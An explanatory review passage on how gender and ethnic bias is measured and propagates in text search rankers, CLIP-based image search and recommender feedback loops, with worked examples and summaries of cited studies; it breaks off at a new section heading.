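Text search returns passages rather than people, so Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020), in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, counted gendered words. In the simpler version of their method, called Boolean, a passage has a male score of 1 if it contains any word from a list that includes "he", "man" and "him", and 0 otherwise. The female score works the same way. Rank Bias, or RaB, is the average difference over the first t passages:

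RaB(t) = (1/t) × Σ (male score of passage i − female score of passage i), for i from 1 to t

Average Rank Bias, or ARaB, which the researchers took from Kulshrestha and colleagues, gives more weight to the top of the list by averaging RaB over every depth:

ARaB(t) = (1/t) × [RaB(1) + RaB(2) + … + RaB(t)]

If a list of ten passages has male words at ranks 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 and female words at ranks 4 and 9, RaB(10) is (5 − 2)/10, or 0.30. The values of RaB from depth 1 to depth 10 are 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.43, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.30, and their average, ARaB(10), is 0.62. Reversing the list leaves RaB(10) at 0.30 but lowers ARaB(10) to 0.03, because most of the male words are then near the bottom. In a list of ten, ARaB gives the first passage 29 times the weight of the last.

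A positive RaB value means a lean towards men, and zero, the reference point, means equal numbers of passages with male and female words. The TF version of the method adds up the logarithms of the word counts. As printed, it gives a passage that uses "he" once a score of zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The Boolean version's figures are easier to interpret.

### The MS MARCO experiment

Rekabsaz and Schedl tested whether neural rankers add gender bias beyond that of BM25, a simple word-matching method. They compared BM25 with six neural models on MS MARCO, whose queries come from real Bing searches. Four of the models (KNRM, MatchPyramid, PACRR and ConvKNRM) compare the embeddings of individual words in the query and passage. They trained each of these twice, once starting from random word embeddings and once from GloVe, a public set of pretrained embeddings. The other two were BERT-Base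 and BERT-Large, pretrained language models that other researchers had fine-tuned on MS MARCO. All six reordered passages that BM25 had already found.

The queries had to be free of gender, since a search for "king" ought to return men. The researchers ran the test queries through all seven rankers. For each ranker they took the 500 queries whose results leaned most towards men and the 500 that leaned most towards women, which gave 3,924 queries after removing duplicates. Three crowd workers then judged whether each query referred to a gender. The majority classed 1,765 as non-gendered, such as "what is the meaning of resurrect", and the experiment used only those.

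All seven rankers leaned towards men. At a cut-off of ten passages, the Boolean RaB was 0.039 for BM25, 0.056 for BERT-Base, 0.052 for BERT-Large, and between 0.041 and 0.047 for the four older neural models. The neural models scored higher than BM25 in more than 90% of the 96 comparisons across models, measures and cut-offs. BERT-Base was much better than BM25 at finding answers, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.342 against 0.192.

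These differences are small. A RaB of 0.039 means that about four more passages in every hundred contain male words than contain female words. For BERT-Base, the figure is between five and six. A person would not notice this on a single page of results, but it could matter across billions of searches.

Comparing random with pretrained embeddings gives better evidence about bias transfer, because the rest of the model stays the same. Pretrained embeddings raised the bias or left it unchanged in 53 of 64 comparisons. This count overstates the strength of the evidence, because the comparisons come from only four models, with overlapping measures and cut-offs on the same queries. At the cut-off of ten, the Boolean RaB changed by 0.002 to 0.007, less than half the gap between BM25 and BERT-Base. So pretraining probably adds some gender bias, but word embeddings alone do not account for BERT's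 higher score.

### Does the result hold up?

Choosing the queries with the most skewed results exaggerates both male and female leanings. These partly cancel out, so the effect on the average is hard to predict. The figures describe an extreme set of queries, so they don't measure the bias of an ordinary search.

RaB also does not subtract the skew of the collection. If male words are more common in MS MARCO, a ranker that ordered passages at random would score above zero too. Rekabsaz and Schedl point out that this does not affect comparisons between rankers on the same collection. It does, however, weaken the finding that every ranker skews towards men.

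In 2021, Rekabsaz and colleagues measured gender skew in search results against a random-order baseline. Their measure, NFaiRR, gives a passage 1 if it has at most one gendered word or a balance of male and female words, and 0 if it has two or more gendered words, all of one gender. Passages ranked higher count for more, and the best possible total is 1. They tested it on 215 MS MARCO queries for which two experts agreed that biased results would be socially harmful. A random order of BM25's top 200 passages scored 0.948, two small BERT rankers scored about 0.85, and BM25 scored 0.786. Every ranker they tested made the top of the list less neutral than chance would, and BM25 did so more than the BERT rankers.

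The reversal also appears on the original 1,765 queries. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) compared BM25 with ten pretrained rankers in *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations*. They objected that NFaiRR gives zero to a list that alternates between all-male and all-female passages, even though the list as a whole is balanced. Their measure, TExFAIR, adds up gendered words across the list and gives 1 to a perfectly balanced one. BM25 scored 0.748 and the pretrained rankers scored between 0.752 and 0.773, with nine of the ten differences statistically significant.

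These results can all be true because RaB keeps the direction of each query's lean when it averages, so opposite leans offset each other, while the later measures ignore direction. Suppose one ranker leans towards men by 0.5 on one query and towards women by 0.4 on another, while a second ranker leans towards men by 0.1 on both. The signed averages are 0.05 and 0.10, so the second ranker looks worse. The averages of the absolute values are 0.45 and 0.10, so the first looks much worse. BM25 may resemble the first ranker, with large leans in both directions, and BERT the second, with a smaller but more consistent lean towards men. Comparing the signed scores query by query would show whether they do.

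Abolghasemi and colleagues also tested how sensitive rankers are to gender by swapping the gendered words and names throughout the collection, so that "he" became "she" and "son" became "daughter". They measured how much each query's top ten results changed, on a scale where 1 means no change. On the 215 sensitive queries, BM25 scored 0.973 and three neural rerankers scored between 0.951 and 0.960. The neural models were a little more sensitive to gender even though their lists were more balanced, so an audit that checks only the balance of the results would miss this sensitivity.

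All these measures are crude because they use gendered words as a stand-in for people. In *Towards Fair Rankings*, Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2025) describe a passage about a boy whose mother brings him to a clinic. It contains both "his" and "her", so a word count scores it as balanced, although the patient is male. To get a better standard, they had crowd workers label 893 MS MARCO passages as biased towards men, biased towards women or neutral. The word-based neutrality score agreed only weakly with these labels (kappa 0.39). The best language model they tried, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reached 0.57, about the same as the agreement among the workers.

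The language model looks less impressive when judged by accuracy. It matched the human label for 82% of passages, compared with 78% for the word count, although the word count only had to decide whether a passage was neutral. Labelling every passage neutral would have scored 71%. Language models can also be biased themselves. Mixtral, another of the models tested, recognised bias in 76% of passages with stereotypes about men but only 63% of those with stereotypes about women.

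Using the human labels, Mousavian and colleagues compared how prominently rankers placed male-biased and female-biased passages. On 20 of the non-gendered queries, the gap was 0.035 for BM25 and 0.009 for BERT-Large. BM25 was again more skewed, but 20 queries are too few to be conclusive.

The evidence on text search is also almost entirely about gender. One likely reason is that pronouns make gender easy to count, while most passages contain no comparable marker of ethnicity or age.

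### Measurements on newer rankers

Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, repeated the RaB test on the 1,765 queries with a ranker built from a 170-million-parameter language model. Before any correction for bias, the ranker had a Boolean RaB of 0.047 at a cut-off of ten and a mean reciprocal rank of 0.334, compared with 0.048 and 0.194 for BM25. A ranker can evidently return much more relevant results than BM25 without a stronger skew towards one gender.

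BM25 scored 0.039 in the 2020 experiment and 0.048 in the newer study, probably because the two used different BM25 settings and word lists. That difference is more than half the original gap between BM25 and BERT-Base, so RaB figures from different papers are comparable only if the set-up is identical. The sign also needs checking, because the 2025 formula subtracts male scores from female ones, the reverse of the original.

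Matched passages give a cleaner test because they differ only in gender. Grep-BiasIR, a dataset of 118 queries, contains male, female and neutral versions of each passage, such as "Why Nursing is a Great Career Choice for Men", "for Women" and "for You". Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff ran these passages through five embedding models in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026). Many passages scored about the same in all three versions, but where scores differed, male versions tended to score higher than female ones, which supports the original finding of a male lean.

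The gendered versions tended to score below the neutral ones, and passages that lost points in the female version usually lost points in the male version too. Much of the effect therefore comes from mentioning a gender at all. Some of the effect is word matching. For the query "when is a partner too tall?", the neutral passage has an advantage because it contains the word "partner".

A similar test works for queries. In languages such as Spanish, many job titles have a masculine and a feminine form, and a job search should return much the same list for both. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (2025) proposes comparing the two lists by rank-biased overlap. Here, this is the share of items the lists have in common down to a given depth, averaged over every depth. Identical lists score 1, but two lists of the same ten items in opposite orders still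 score 0.35. The method needs no reference distribution, so it avoids the argument over whether to use equal shares or census figures. However, it cannot detect a ranker that returns the same skewed list for both forms of the title.

The models that Chen and Afzali and their colleagues tested are much smaller than the language models that now rank search results. Whether the male lean persists in the larger models is an open question, and testing them on the matched passages would take little effort.

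### Whether people perceive the bias

A measured skew matters more if it changes how people judge the results. *Do Perceived Gender Biases in Retrieval Results Affect Relevance Judgements?* (Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues, 2022) used six queries from Grep-BiasIR, including "how to become ceo" and "how to easily clean at home". For each version of a passage, 50 crowd workers rated relevance from 0 to 3. The researchers expected higher ratings when the gender in the passage fitted the stereotype.

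For relevant passages, the difference was in the expected direction for five of the six queries, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was for the cleaning query, where the female version averaged 2.10 and the male version 1.76 (p = 0.053). Chance alone would put at least five of six differences in the expected direction about 11% of the time. For irrelevant passages, the workers rated the male version higher for all six queries, whatever the stereotype. The only significant result went against the stereotype, and one significant result among twelve tests is unsurprising.

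The study is too small to rule out an effect, and even a slight effect would matter because rankers train on relevance ratings like these. The study also did not examine whether the workers noticed any bias, but Krieg and colleagues cite an earlier image-search experiment in which participants with sexist attitudes were less likely to identify and report gender-biased results.

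## How associations in image captions reach image search

Measurements of text search can show that a ranker favours one gender, but they rarely show the source of the bias. The source is easier to trace in image search because the LAION-400M dataset and several models trained on it are public. The training method is also simple enough that one can predict, with a few lines of algebra, how imbalanced captions should affect a ranking.

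### Matching pictures to captions

The method comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained on 400 million captioned images from the web.

1. The program draws a batch of captioned pictures, 32,768 of them in CLIP's case.
2. The two networks turn the pictures and captions into embeddings of length 1.
3. The program computes the cosine of every picture with every caption, about a billion in all, and multiplies each by a constant to get a score.
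4. For each caption, it applies the loss formula given earlier, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the scores assign to the right picture. It then does the same for each picture across all the captions, and averages the two losses.
5. It adjusts both networks slightly to lower the loss.

The constant in step 3 is the 1/τ of that formula. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) gives τ as 0.01 at the end of CLIP's pretraining, which makes the constant 100. Suppose a caption has a cosine of 0.30 with the right picture and 0.25 and 0.20 with two wrong ones. Without the constant, the right picture would get a probability of 35%, barely above the 33% of a random guess. With it, the scores are 30, 25 and 20, and the probability is 99.3%. A difference of a few hundredths in cosine can therefore change CLIP's probabilities a lot.

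To search a photo collection, the search engine embeds the query with the text network and ranks the photos by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the query's. The model is used zero-shot, so no later training corrects what it learned from captions.

### Why co-occurrence becomes similarity

For each caption y, the batch contains the picture that came with it and other pictures drawn at random from the dataset. p(x) is how often picture x occurs in the data, and p(x | y) is how often it occurs with caption y.

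If picture i is the right one for caption y, the probability of drawing this batch is p(xᵢ | y) times the product of p(xₖ) over every other picture k. This equals p(xᵢ | y) / p(xᵢ) times the product of p(xₖ) over all the pictures. That product is the same whichever picture is right, so it cancels, and the true probability that picture i belongs to the caption is its ratio p(xᵢ | y) / p(xᵢ) divided by the sum of these ratios over the batch.

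The model's probabilities have the same form, with exp(score) in place of the ratio. A negative-log loss is lowest on average when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, so exp(score) must be proportional to the ratio. Taking logarithms gives:

score(x, y) = ln [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ] + constant

The fraction is how often the picture and caption occur together, divided by how often they would by chance. Matching captions to pictures alone would allow a different constant for each caption, and matching pictures to captions alone would allow a different one for each picture. Because the loss includes both, the constant must be the same for every pair. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) state this result formally in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, using the usual name for the fraction's logarithm, pointwise mutual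 information.

Suppose women make up 45% of the people in a dataset, close to their share of the people with a gender label in LAION-400M, but 80% (an invented figure) of the people in pictures with "nurse" in the caption. Women's share in the "nurse" pictures is then 0.80/0.45, or 1.78, times their overall share, and men's is 0.20/0.55, or 0.36, times theirs. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.58 and −1.01, so if two pictures differ only in the person's gender, the woman's should score 1.59 higher for "nurse". Dividing by 100 gives a cosine gap of about 0.016.

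The effect of such a small difference depends on how much cosines vary for other reasons, such as uniforms, lighting and backgrounds. The table assumes a pool with equal numbers of women and men, and normally distributed cosines within each gender.

| Standard deviation of cosines within each gender | Women in the top tenth | Women in the top hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 99% |
| 0.02 | 81% | 90% |
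| 0.04 | 67% | 75% |

With a standard deviation of 0.02, the share of women in the top tenth of results is, by coincidence, about the same as in the captions. An association can be stronger or weaker in the results than in the data, and it is always stronger near the top, where people look, than further down.

The score gap is the logarithm of an odds ratio, which here is (80/20) / (45/55), or 4.9. Including every picture of a woman twice to correct the data would double both odds but leave their ratio, and therefore the ranking for "nurse", unchanged. In theory, then, association bias affects a model of this kind, but representation bias does not.

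Real models only approximate this. Uesaka and colleagues point out that training may not find the best solution, and that a cosine between two points cannot express every pattern of co-occurrence. For example, a picture and caption that never occur together would need a score of minus infinity. The networks also have less to learn from when a group has few pictures, so representation bias can still do harm.

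### What CLIP returns from a balanced set of faces

Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, tested such models on FairFace, a pool much like the one in the example, with 108,501 face photographs balanced by gender and across seven ethnic groups. They compiled So-B-IT, a list of 374 words in ten categories such as occupation, crime and religion, and put each word into a phrase like "a photo of a nurse". For each phrase, they took the 100 faces with the highest cosines and counted how many belonged to each group.

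They scored each count by normalised entropy, which is 1 when all groups have equal shares and 0 when one group fills the whole list. A list with 81 women and 19 men would score 0.70. Gender bias was by far the strongest for occupations, while ethnic bias was strongest for words about religion, politics and education. OpenCLIP is a family of public models built to CLIP's design, and the one tested was trained on LAION-2B, the larger successor to LAION-400M. For "homemaker", more than half of the faces it returned were of Indian women, who made up about a fourteenth of the pool. Of the crime words, it associated "terrorist" most closely with Middle Eastern faces, whose average cosine similarity to the word was about one standard deviation above that of all other faces.

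The other models were OpenAI's CLIP, a version pretrained on faces from LAION-400M, and a version that other researchers had corrected for gender bias. An audit of gender bias would have ranked the four models in nearly the opposite order from an audit of ethnic bias. OpenCLIP had the strongest gender bias and the weakest ethnic bias. The reverse was true of the corrected model, which linked Middle Eastern men with "terrorist" even more closely than OpenAI's CLIP did.

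Testing image search on photos that show only faces exaggerates the skew a user would see. A face doesn't show whether someone is a homemaker, so the model has little to sort by except apparent gender, age and ethnicity. In a real photo collection, kitchens and aprons would also affect the cosine similarity between the query and each image. However, using only faces leaves few explanations for the skew besides the model's demographic associations.

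To look for the source, Hamidieh and colleagues counted pronouns in LAION-400M captions. Of the 18,742 captions with "nurse" and a gendered pronoun, 69% had a female pronoun, as did 72% of those for "maid". For "CEO", 74% had a male pronoun. Using 69% instead of 80% in the example above would reduce the score gap from 1.59 to about 1.0. These counts are suggestive at best. They cover seven words, which the researchers picked because the model had already shown a stereotype for them, and they come from LAION-400M, whereas the OpenCLIP model in the test was trained on LAION-2B.

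### Predicting a model's bias from its training data

Girrbach and colleagues ran a much larger test, using their gender labels for the people in LAION-400M. They kept the So-B-IT words, and the social categories that Guilbeault and colleagues had used for Google Images, that occur at least 100 times in the captions. This left 356 So-B-IT words and 2,261 social categories. For each word, they took the pictures that show only women or only men and computed the share that show women.

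They then measured how strongly CLIP models trained on LAION-400M associated the same words with women or men. Each word's score is its average cosine similarity to pictures of women minus its average cosine similarity to pictures of men, divided by the standard deviation of all those similarities. Finally, they fitted a straight line to predict these scores from the share of women in the data.

For the Guilbeault categories, the linear fit had an R² of 0.71 on test images from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 on two image sets from other sources. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. The researchers also had two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, make 100 images per category and counted the women. R² was 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other, although both were trained on parts of a larger LAION dataset. For CLIP, R² was lower with the So-B-IT words, probably because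 many of them are adjectives that also describe things other than people.

The paper summarises this as the data predicting 60–70% of the models' gender bias. That percentage is R², the share of the variation between words that the line accounts for. An R² of 0.64 means that the data is a good guide to whether a model leans further towards women for "nurse" than for "plumber", not that 64% of the lean for "nurse" came from the data. R² cannot show whether training amplifies the bias, because the line would fit just as well if a model doubled every lean it learned or shifted every word towards men by the same amount.

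A good fit does not prove that the LAION-400M captions caused a model's gender bias, since pictures of nurses probably show mostly women in any large crawl of the web. Running the same regression on models trained on other data would help test this. If the LAION-400M counts predicted the bias of those models equally well, the fit would reflect stereotypes common to the whole web more than anything specific to LAION-400M.

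The shape of the relationship only weakly supports the algebra. In theory, the lean should follow the logarithm of the odds, which is nearly straight between 20% and 80% and bends only at the extremes. Girrbach and colleagues found some curvature, but curved fits raised R² by only one to three percentage points. They suggest that much of the remaining variation comes from indirect links, in which a word gains a gender association from another word that often appears with it.

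The regression was inconclusive for ethnicity because too few captions pair the chosen words with people who are not White. LAION-400M links Middle Eastern people with crime, and OpenCLIP ranks Middle Eastern faces high for "terrorist", but so far these findings match only in direction. Nobody has shown across many words that associations in the dataset predict the model's rankings.

### From embeddings to retrieved items

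Many audits test a model's embeddings without running a search. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) checked whether such tests predict what a search returns. They tested Salesforce's BLIP-2 and two sizes of OpenAI's CLIP across six groups: Asian, Black and White men and women.

One of their eight experiments started from photographs of people who had stated their own ethnicity and gender. The researchers blended photographs within each group to make 1,000 faces per group. They measured how much closer each face's embedding was to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones. They then used the face as a query, retrieved the 500 closest of about 20,000 words, and averaged how positive people had rated those words. Finally, they correlated the two numbers across the 1,000 faces.

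The experiments gave 114 such correlations, averaging 0.83. In the embeddings, Black women and Black men had the most negative associations and Asian women the most positive. Faces closer to negative words also retrieved more negative words.

Much of this correlation follows from the method, because the embedding test and the search use cosines from the same model. Ghate and colleagues reply that the link still varies between groups. When BLIP-2 retrieved emotional pictures for sentences naming a group, the correlation was 0.86 for White women but only 0.53 for Black men and 0.51 for Asian men. They attribute the low values to scarce data, noting that books mention Black and Asian men less often than White men.

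That explanation is less certain than the measured correlations. In another experiment, which tested whether a group's name retrieved its faces, BLIP-2's correlation was 0.86 for Black women and 0.53 for White women. The researchers attribute this reversal to writers seldom specifying "White" when they mention a woman. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers offered them after seeing the results. A low correlation means that the embedding test is a poor guide to a group's search results, so an auditor has to run the searches. It does not mean that the group suffers less bias.

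All this applies to zero-shot use, where a CLIP model is used without further training. *From Global to Local* (2025) found that the link between a model's original bias and its later behaviour weakens when developers train it further as part of another system.

### Which datasets go with more bias

Hundreds of versions of CLIP now exist, so researchers can study what the more biased ones have in common. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 embedding tests on 131 CLIP models, with between 102 million and 5 billion parameters, in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. Each test measured whether a model placed one of two groups closer to pleasant words or pictures. They then used a regression to relate the 3,406 results to each model's design, number of parameters, training dataset and dataset size.

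Only the choice of training dataset had a significant effect; the number of parameters, the model's design and the dataset's size did not. Models trained on DFN scored 0.61 standard deviations higher than models trained on Conceptual 12M, and models trained on LAION, OpenAI's private data and five other collections scored between 0.31 and 0.40 higher. DFN's makers had used a neural network to pick the best image-caption pairs from a crawl, and in Conceptual 12M people's names had been replaced with a generic word.

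The finding about DFN fits the earlier evidence that CLIP filters favour pairs matching associations the filter model already has. But the bias scores also count associations that do not harm people. Of the five kinds of test, one compares flowers with insects and another compares musical instruments with weapons, and a model that associates flowers more strongly than insects with pleasantness gets a higher bias score. In the gender tests, a higher score means a more pleasant association with women, so a model that favoured men would appear less biased. Part of DFN's high score may reflect better learning of harmless associations.

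*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, a 2026 study by Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, seems to contradict the result on filtering. It tested 194 models on two tasks where a misleading cue can cause errors. In one, models classify celebrities as blonde or not, and they usually make mistakes on blond men because most blonde celebrities in the set are women. In the other, models classify cars as urban or country types against backgrounds that may not match. Each model's score is its accuracy on the group it gets wrong most often.

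On the cars, models trained on a filtered set of about 2 billion pairs averaged 78.7%, and models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size averaged 54.1%. The paper presents this 25-point gap as the benefit of careful curation. The filter made almost no difference on the faces, where the same two groups of models averaged 78.0% and 77.7%.

Larger models did no better on the faces either. In 26 comparisons where only network size changed, accuracy for the worst-performing group fell in 16 and rose in 10. But models trained on more data tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.57. This is encouraging for recognition errors but does not settle whether more data reduces bias in ranking. A picture shows whether a man is blond, so a better model can get that right. A search for "nurse" over photos showing only faces has no right answer, and a model that recognises blond men perfectly can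 still rank women first.

### The dispute over dataset size

The idea that more data reduces bias in ranking goes back to *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (Berg, Hall and colleagues, 2022). They ranked FairFace photographs for phrases such as "a photo of a good person" and computed MaxSkew@1000, which measures how overrepresented the more common gender is in the top 1,000 results. For three models with image networks of the same size, it was 0.233 with 400 million image-caption pairs of training data, 0.259 with 15 million and 0.292 with 5.6 million. If exactly half the photographs in the pool were of women, these values would mean that the more common gender took about 63%, 65% and 67% of the top 1,000 places.

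The trend is slight and has exceptions. A model trained on 15 million pairs, with a larger network and an extra training task, scored 0.206, better than the 400-million-pair model in that comparison. The three datasets differed in source as well as size, and one included video, so comparing these nine models cannot separate the effects of size and source.

LAION-400M and LAION-2B have sources that are more alike, and in this comparison the larger dataset looks worse. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) had CLIP models choose among eight labels, including "human being" and "criminal", for 597 photographs of faces. For Black men, the average probability assigned to "criminal" rose from 0.22 with the smaller dataset to 0.65 with the larger one, while accuracy on a standard recognition test improved by 1.5%. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024)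 extended the comparison to 14 models. Mozilla Foundation's summary of that work, *Scaling Generative AI Datasets Disproportionately Scales Racist Outputs* (2024), reports that the probability of labelling Black and Latino people as criminals increased with dataset size.

The labels are offensive however often they are used, but the method magnifies small changes. Because scores are 100 times the cosine, a shift of only 0.019 relative to the other labels raises a label's probability for one picture from 0.22 to 0.65. That shift is about the size of the gap in the nurse example. It matters a lot when the model must choose a label, but its effect on a search depends on how widely the other images' cosines vary.

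*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP models trained on the two LAION datasets. A larger image network reduced gender skew in OpenAI's models but increased both gender and ethnic skew in the OpenCLIP models. The paper concludes that the source of the data matters more than the size of the dataset or the model. OpenAI has not released its dataset, so outside researchers cannot tell which of its properties made the difference.

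The algebra suggests why dataset size has no consistent effect on bias. A larger random sample from the same source contains "nurse" captions with the same share of women, so the score that training aims for doesn't change. Extra data only helps the model get closer to that score. For common words, 400 million pairs may already be enough, but more data could let a model learn a stereotype it had missed because the words were rare or the pattern faint. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found something like this in 43 CLIP models, where the subtler human prejudices about faces appeared only in models trained on the largest dataset.

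However, a change in the mix of image-caption pairs could also explain the worse results, because LAION-2B is not just a larger random sample of the pairs in LAION-400M. *FairDeDup* (2024) came closer to testing size alone by training CLIP-type models on LAION-400M with and without its near-duplicate images. Removing the duplicates made some biases stronger and others weaker. But near-duplicates are not a random part of the data, so removing them also changed the mix. Training the same network on random halves, quarters and eighths of one dataset would isolate the effect of size.

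## How feeds and recommenders inherit skew from posts and clicks

Many recommenders learn from a log of which users clicked, bought or rated which items, rather than from captions or other text. Such a log can disadvantage both the people who supply the items and the people who receive the recommendations. Ekstrand and colleagues distinguish between fairness to these two groups, which they call providers and consumers. A novelist loses readers if the system seldom recommends her books, and a reader gets poor suggestions if few other users share his tastes.

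### How the majority shapes the embeddings

An interaction log is a table with a row for each user, a column for each item, and mostly empty cells. Recommenders built on user and item embeddings fill the empty cells by predicting a score for each user-item pair. Each embedding has far fewer numbers than the table has columns, so the model can keep only the strongest patterns. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) proves that when a majority and a minority like different items, a model that can learn only a limited amount loses the minority's preferences first and recommends the majority's favourites to everyone.

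In an example with 100 users and two films, 80 users rate the popular film 1 and the niche film 0, while the other 20 rate the popular film 0.2 and the niche film 1. If each embedding is a single number, the closest fit to these ratings, by squared error, predicts that a user in the minority would rate the popular film 0.26 and the niche film 0.02, which reverses that user's real preference. With two numbers per embedding, the model could reproduce every rating exactly. Real embeddings have many more numbers, but real users also have many more kinds of taste, and the model still loses the weakest patterns first.

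Fedorova and colleagues found the same problem in a small language model they fine-tuned on logs from the book site Goodreads. It mostly recommended popular young-adult books to readers who would have preferred niche ones. When the researchers added some niche titles to mainstream readers' shelves in the logs, the niche readers' recommendations improved significantly, with hardly any loss of overall accuracy. Real readers have organised campaigns of this kind on TikTok to promote marginalised authors.

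Popularity gives mainstream items a second advantage. Each recorded click moves an item's embedding slightly towards the embedding of the user who clicked. *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) explains that the users who click a popular item are close to a cross-section of all users, so each click moves the item further towards the average user. Niche items each move in their own direction, so popularity becomes the main way item embeddings differ. *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* (2024) found that the strongest pattern in the scores of three trained recommenders on three datasets also closely matched item popularity.

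Popularity can be a proxy for a demographic attribute such as gender. If publishers used to promote novels by men more heavily, those novels collected more clicks, and a model that learns from the clicks will keep favouring them after the publishers stop. The advantage can also grow. In a test of a model from the music service Deezer on Spotify playlists, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that songs common in the training data received more than their share of recommendations, while many rare songs received none. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs get equal exposure and close to 1 when a few get nearly all of it, was 0.87.

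### An early test with book authors

In *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, Ekstrand and Kluver (2018) asked whether recommenders reproduce the balance of male and female authors in their logs. They matched books from Amazon, Goodreads and BookCrossing, a readers' community, to library records of the authors' gender. They took 1,000 readers from each site and had four standard recommenders produce 50 suggestions for each reader. The table shows the share of books written by women, counting only books whose author's gender was on record.

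| | Amazon | BookCrossing | Goodreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All books with ratings or other interactions | 30.6% | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| Average reader's history | 39.4% | 41.0% | 44.8% |
| Average recommendations, lowest and highest of the four | 36.5–40.1% | 39.3–45.4% | 42.2–49.1% |

The recommendations stayed within five percentage points of the readers' own histories. Whether they count as skewed depends on the distribution they are compared with, as it does for search results. All the averages are below an equal share, but well above the 22.7% of books in the US Library of Congress that are by women.

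Each reader's recommendations mostly followed their habits, so readers with more books by women in their history were recommended more books by women. Recommenders that used star ratings, rather than just which books someone had picked up, responded less to a reader's history. They gave a reader with an evenly balanced history more books by men.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the algorithms are old. The data also had large gaps, with no author on record for 53% of the Goodreads books. Still, the results show that a recommender trained on a skewed log does not always make the skew worse in a single pass, though recommenders in practice go through many passes.

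### How a small lead grows

When clicks on one version's lists train the next version, the result is a feedback loop. Imagine a feed with equally good posts by men and women, in which men's posts start with 55% of the clicks. Viewers click on a fixed fraction of what they see, whoever wrote it. If *s* is men's share of past clicks and the feed allocates exposure in proportion to clicks raised to the power *a*, men's share in the next round is:

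next share = sᵃ / (sᵃ + (1 − s)ᵃ)

If exposure is proportional to clicks (*a* = 1), the share stays at 55%. If exposure is proportional to the square of clicks (*a* = 2), the share rises to 60% in the first round, from 0.3025 / (0.3025 + 0.2025), and keeps growing.

| Round | Proportional to clicks | Square of the latest clicks | Square of all clicks so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | 55% | 55% |
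| 1 | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 55% | 69% | 65% |
| 3 | 55% | 83% | 69% |

Ranking tends to make exposure more than proportional to past clicks, because a slightly higher score can put a post in a much more visible position. The last column shows that keeping old clicks in the training data slows the growth, because each new round is a smaller part of the total, but it also preserves old inequalities for longer. Even the proportional feed is not neutral, since it permanently maintains a lead that the men's posts did not earn. The lead shrinks only if *a* is below 1, which means giving less popular posts more exposure than their share of past clicks.

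In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated a feedback loop with MovieLens, a public dataset of about a million film ratings. Women were 28% of its 6,040 users and supplied 25% of the ratings. In each of 20 rounds, a recommender gave every simulated user a list of films. The user picked a film, more likely one near the top, and the pick was added to the training data. With all three recommenders tested, the average popularity of the recommended films rose from round to round.

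The loop moved both groups' recorded mix of genres away from where it started, and women's moved further. Women's mix moved towards the original mix for all users, which mostly reflected men's ratings, while men's moved slightly away from it. The simulation probably exaggerates the effect, because its users chose films by their position in the list and never turned down one they would dislike. It also changed only the profiles in the system, not any real person's taste.

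Evidence from commercial services is harder to get. *Stay or Stray* (2026) used about 410 million interactions on a music platform to simulate what would happen next, and popularity bias emerged in the simulation too. In the platform's logs, users who left had tended to click on songs lower in their lists, which suggests niche tastes. Their departure would leave the next model with even less data about such tastes.

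*Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure* (2026) used bots to track which political videos YouTube recommended, and found gender bias in both the amount of political content and how it clustered. A simple recommender trained on interaction patterns reproduced the bias. Such patterns are therefore enough to cause a gender skew, though they may not be what caused YouTube's.

Recent work looks at several biases acting at once. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes seven and argues that the feedback loop strengthens them all. *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (Mansoury, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines two of them together. Popularity bias means that a few items collect most of the ratings. In MovieLens, for example, 20% of the films have about 65% of the ratings. Positivity bias means that high ratings are overrepresented, because people mostly rate what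 they like. In four datasets, the high ratings were concentrated on the popular items, so those items gained from both the number of ratings and their values.

That study measured exposure for items, not demographic groups. Its results apply to women or ethnic minorities only where their work starts out less popular, and an auditor would need to check whether it does on each service.

### Language models that choose posts

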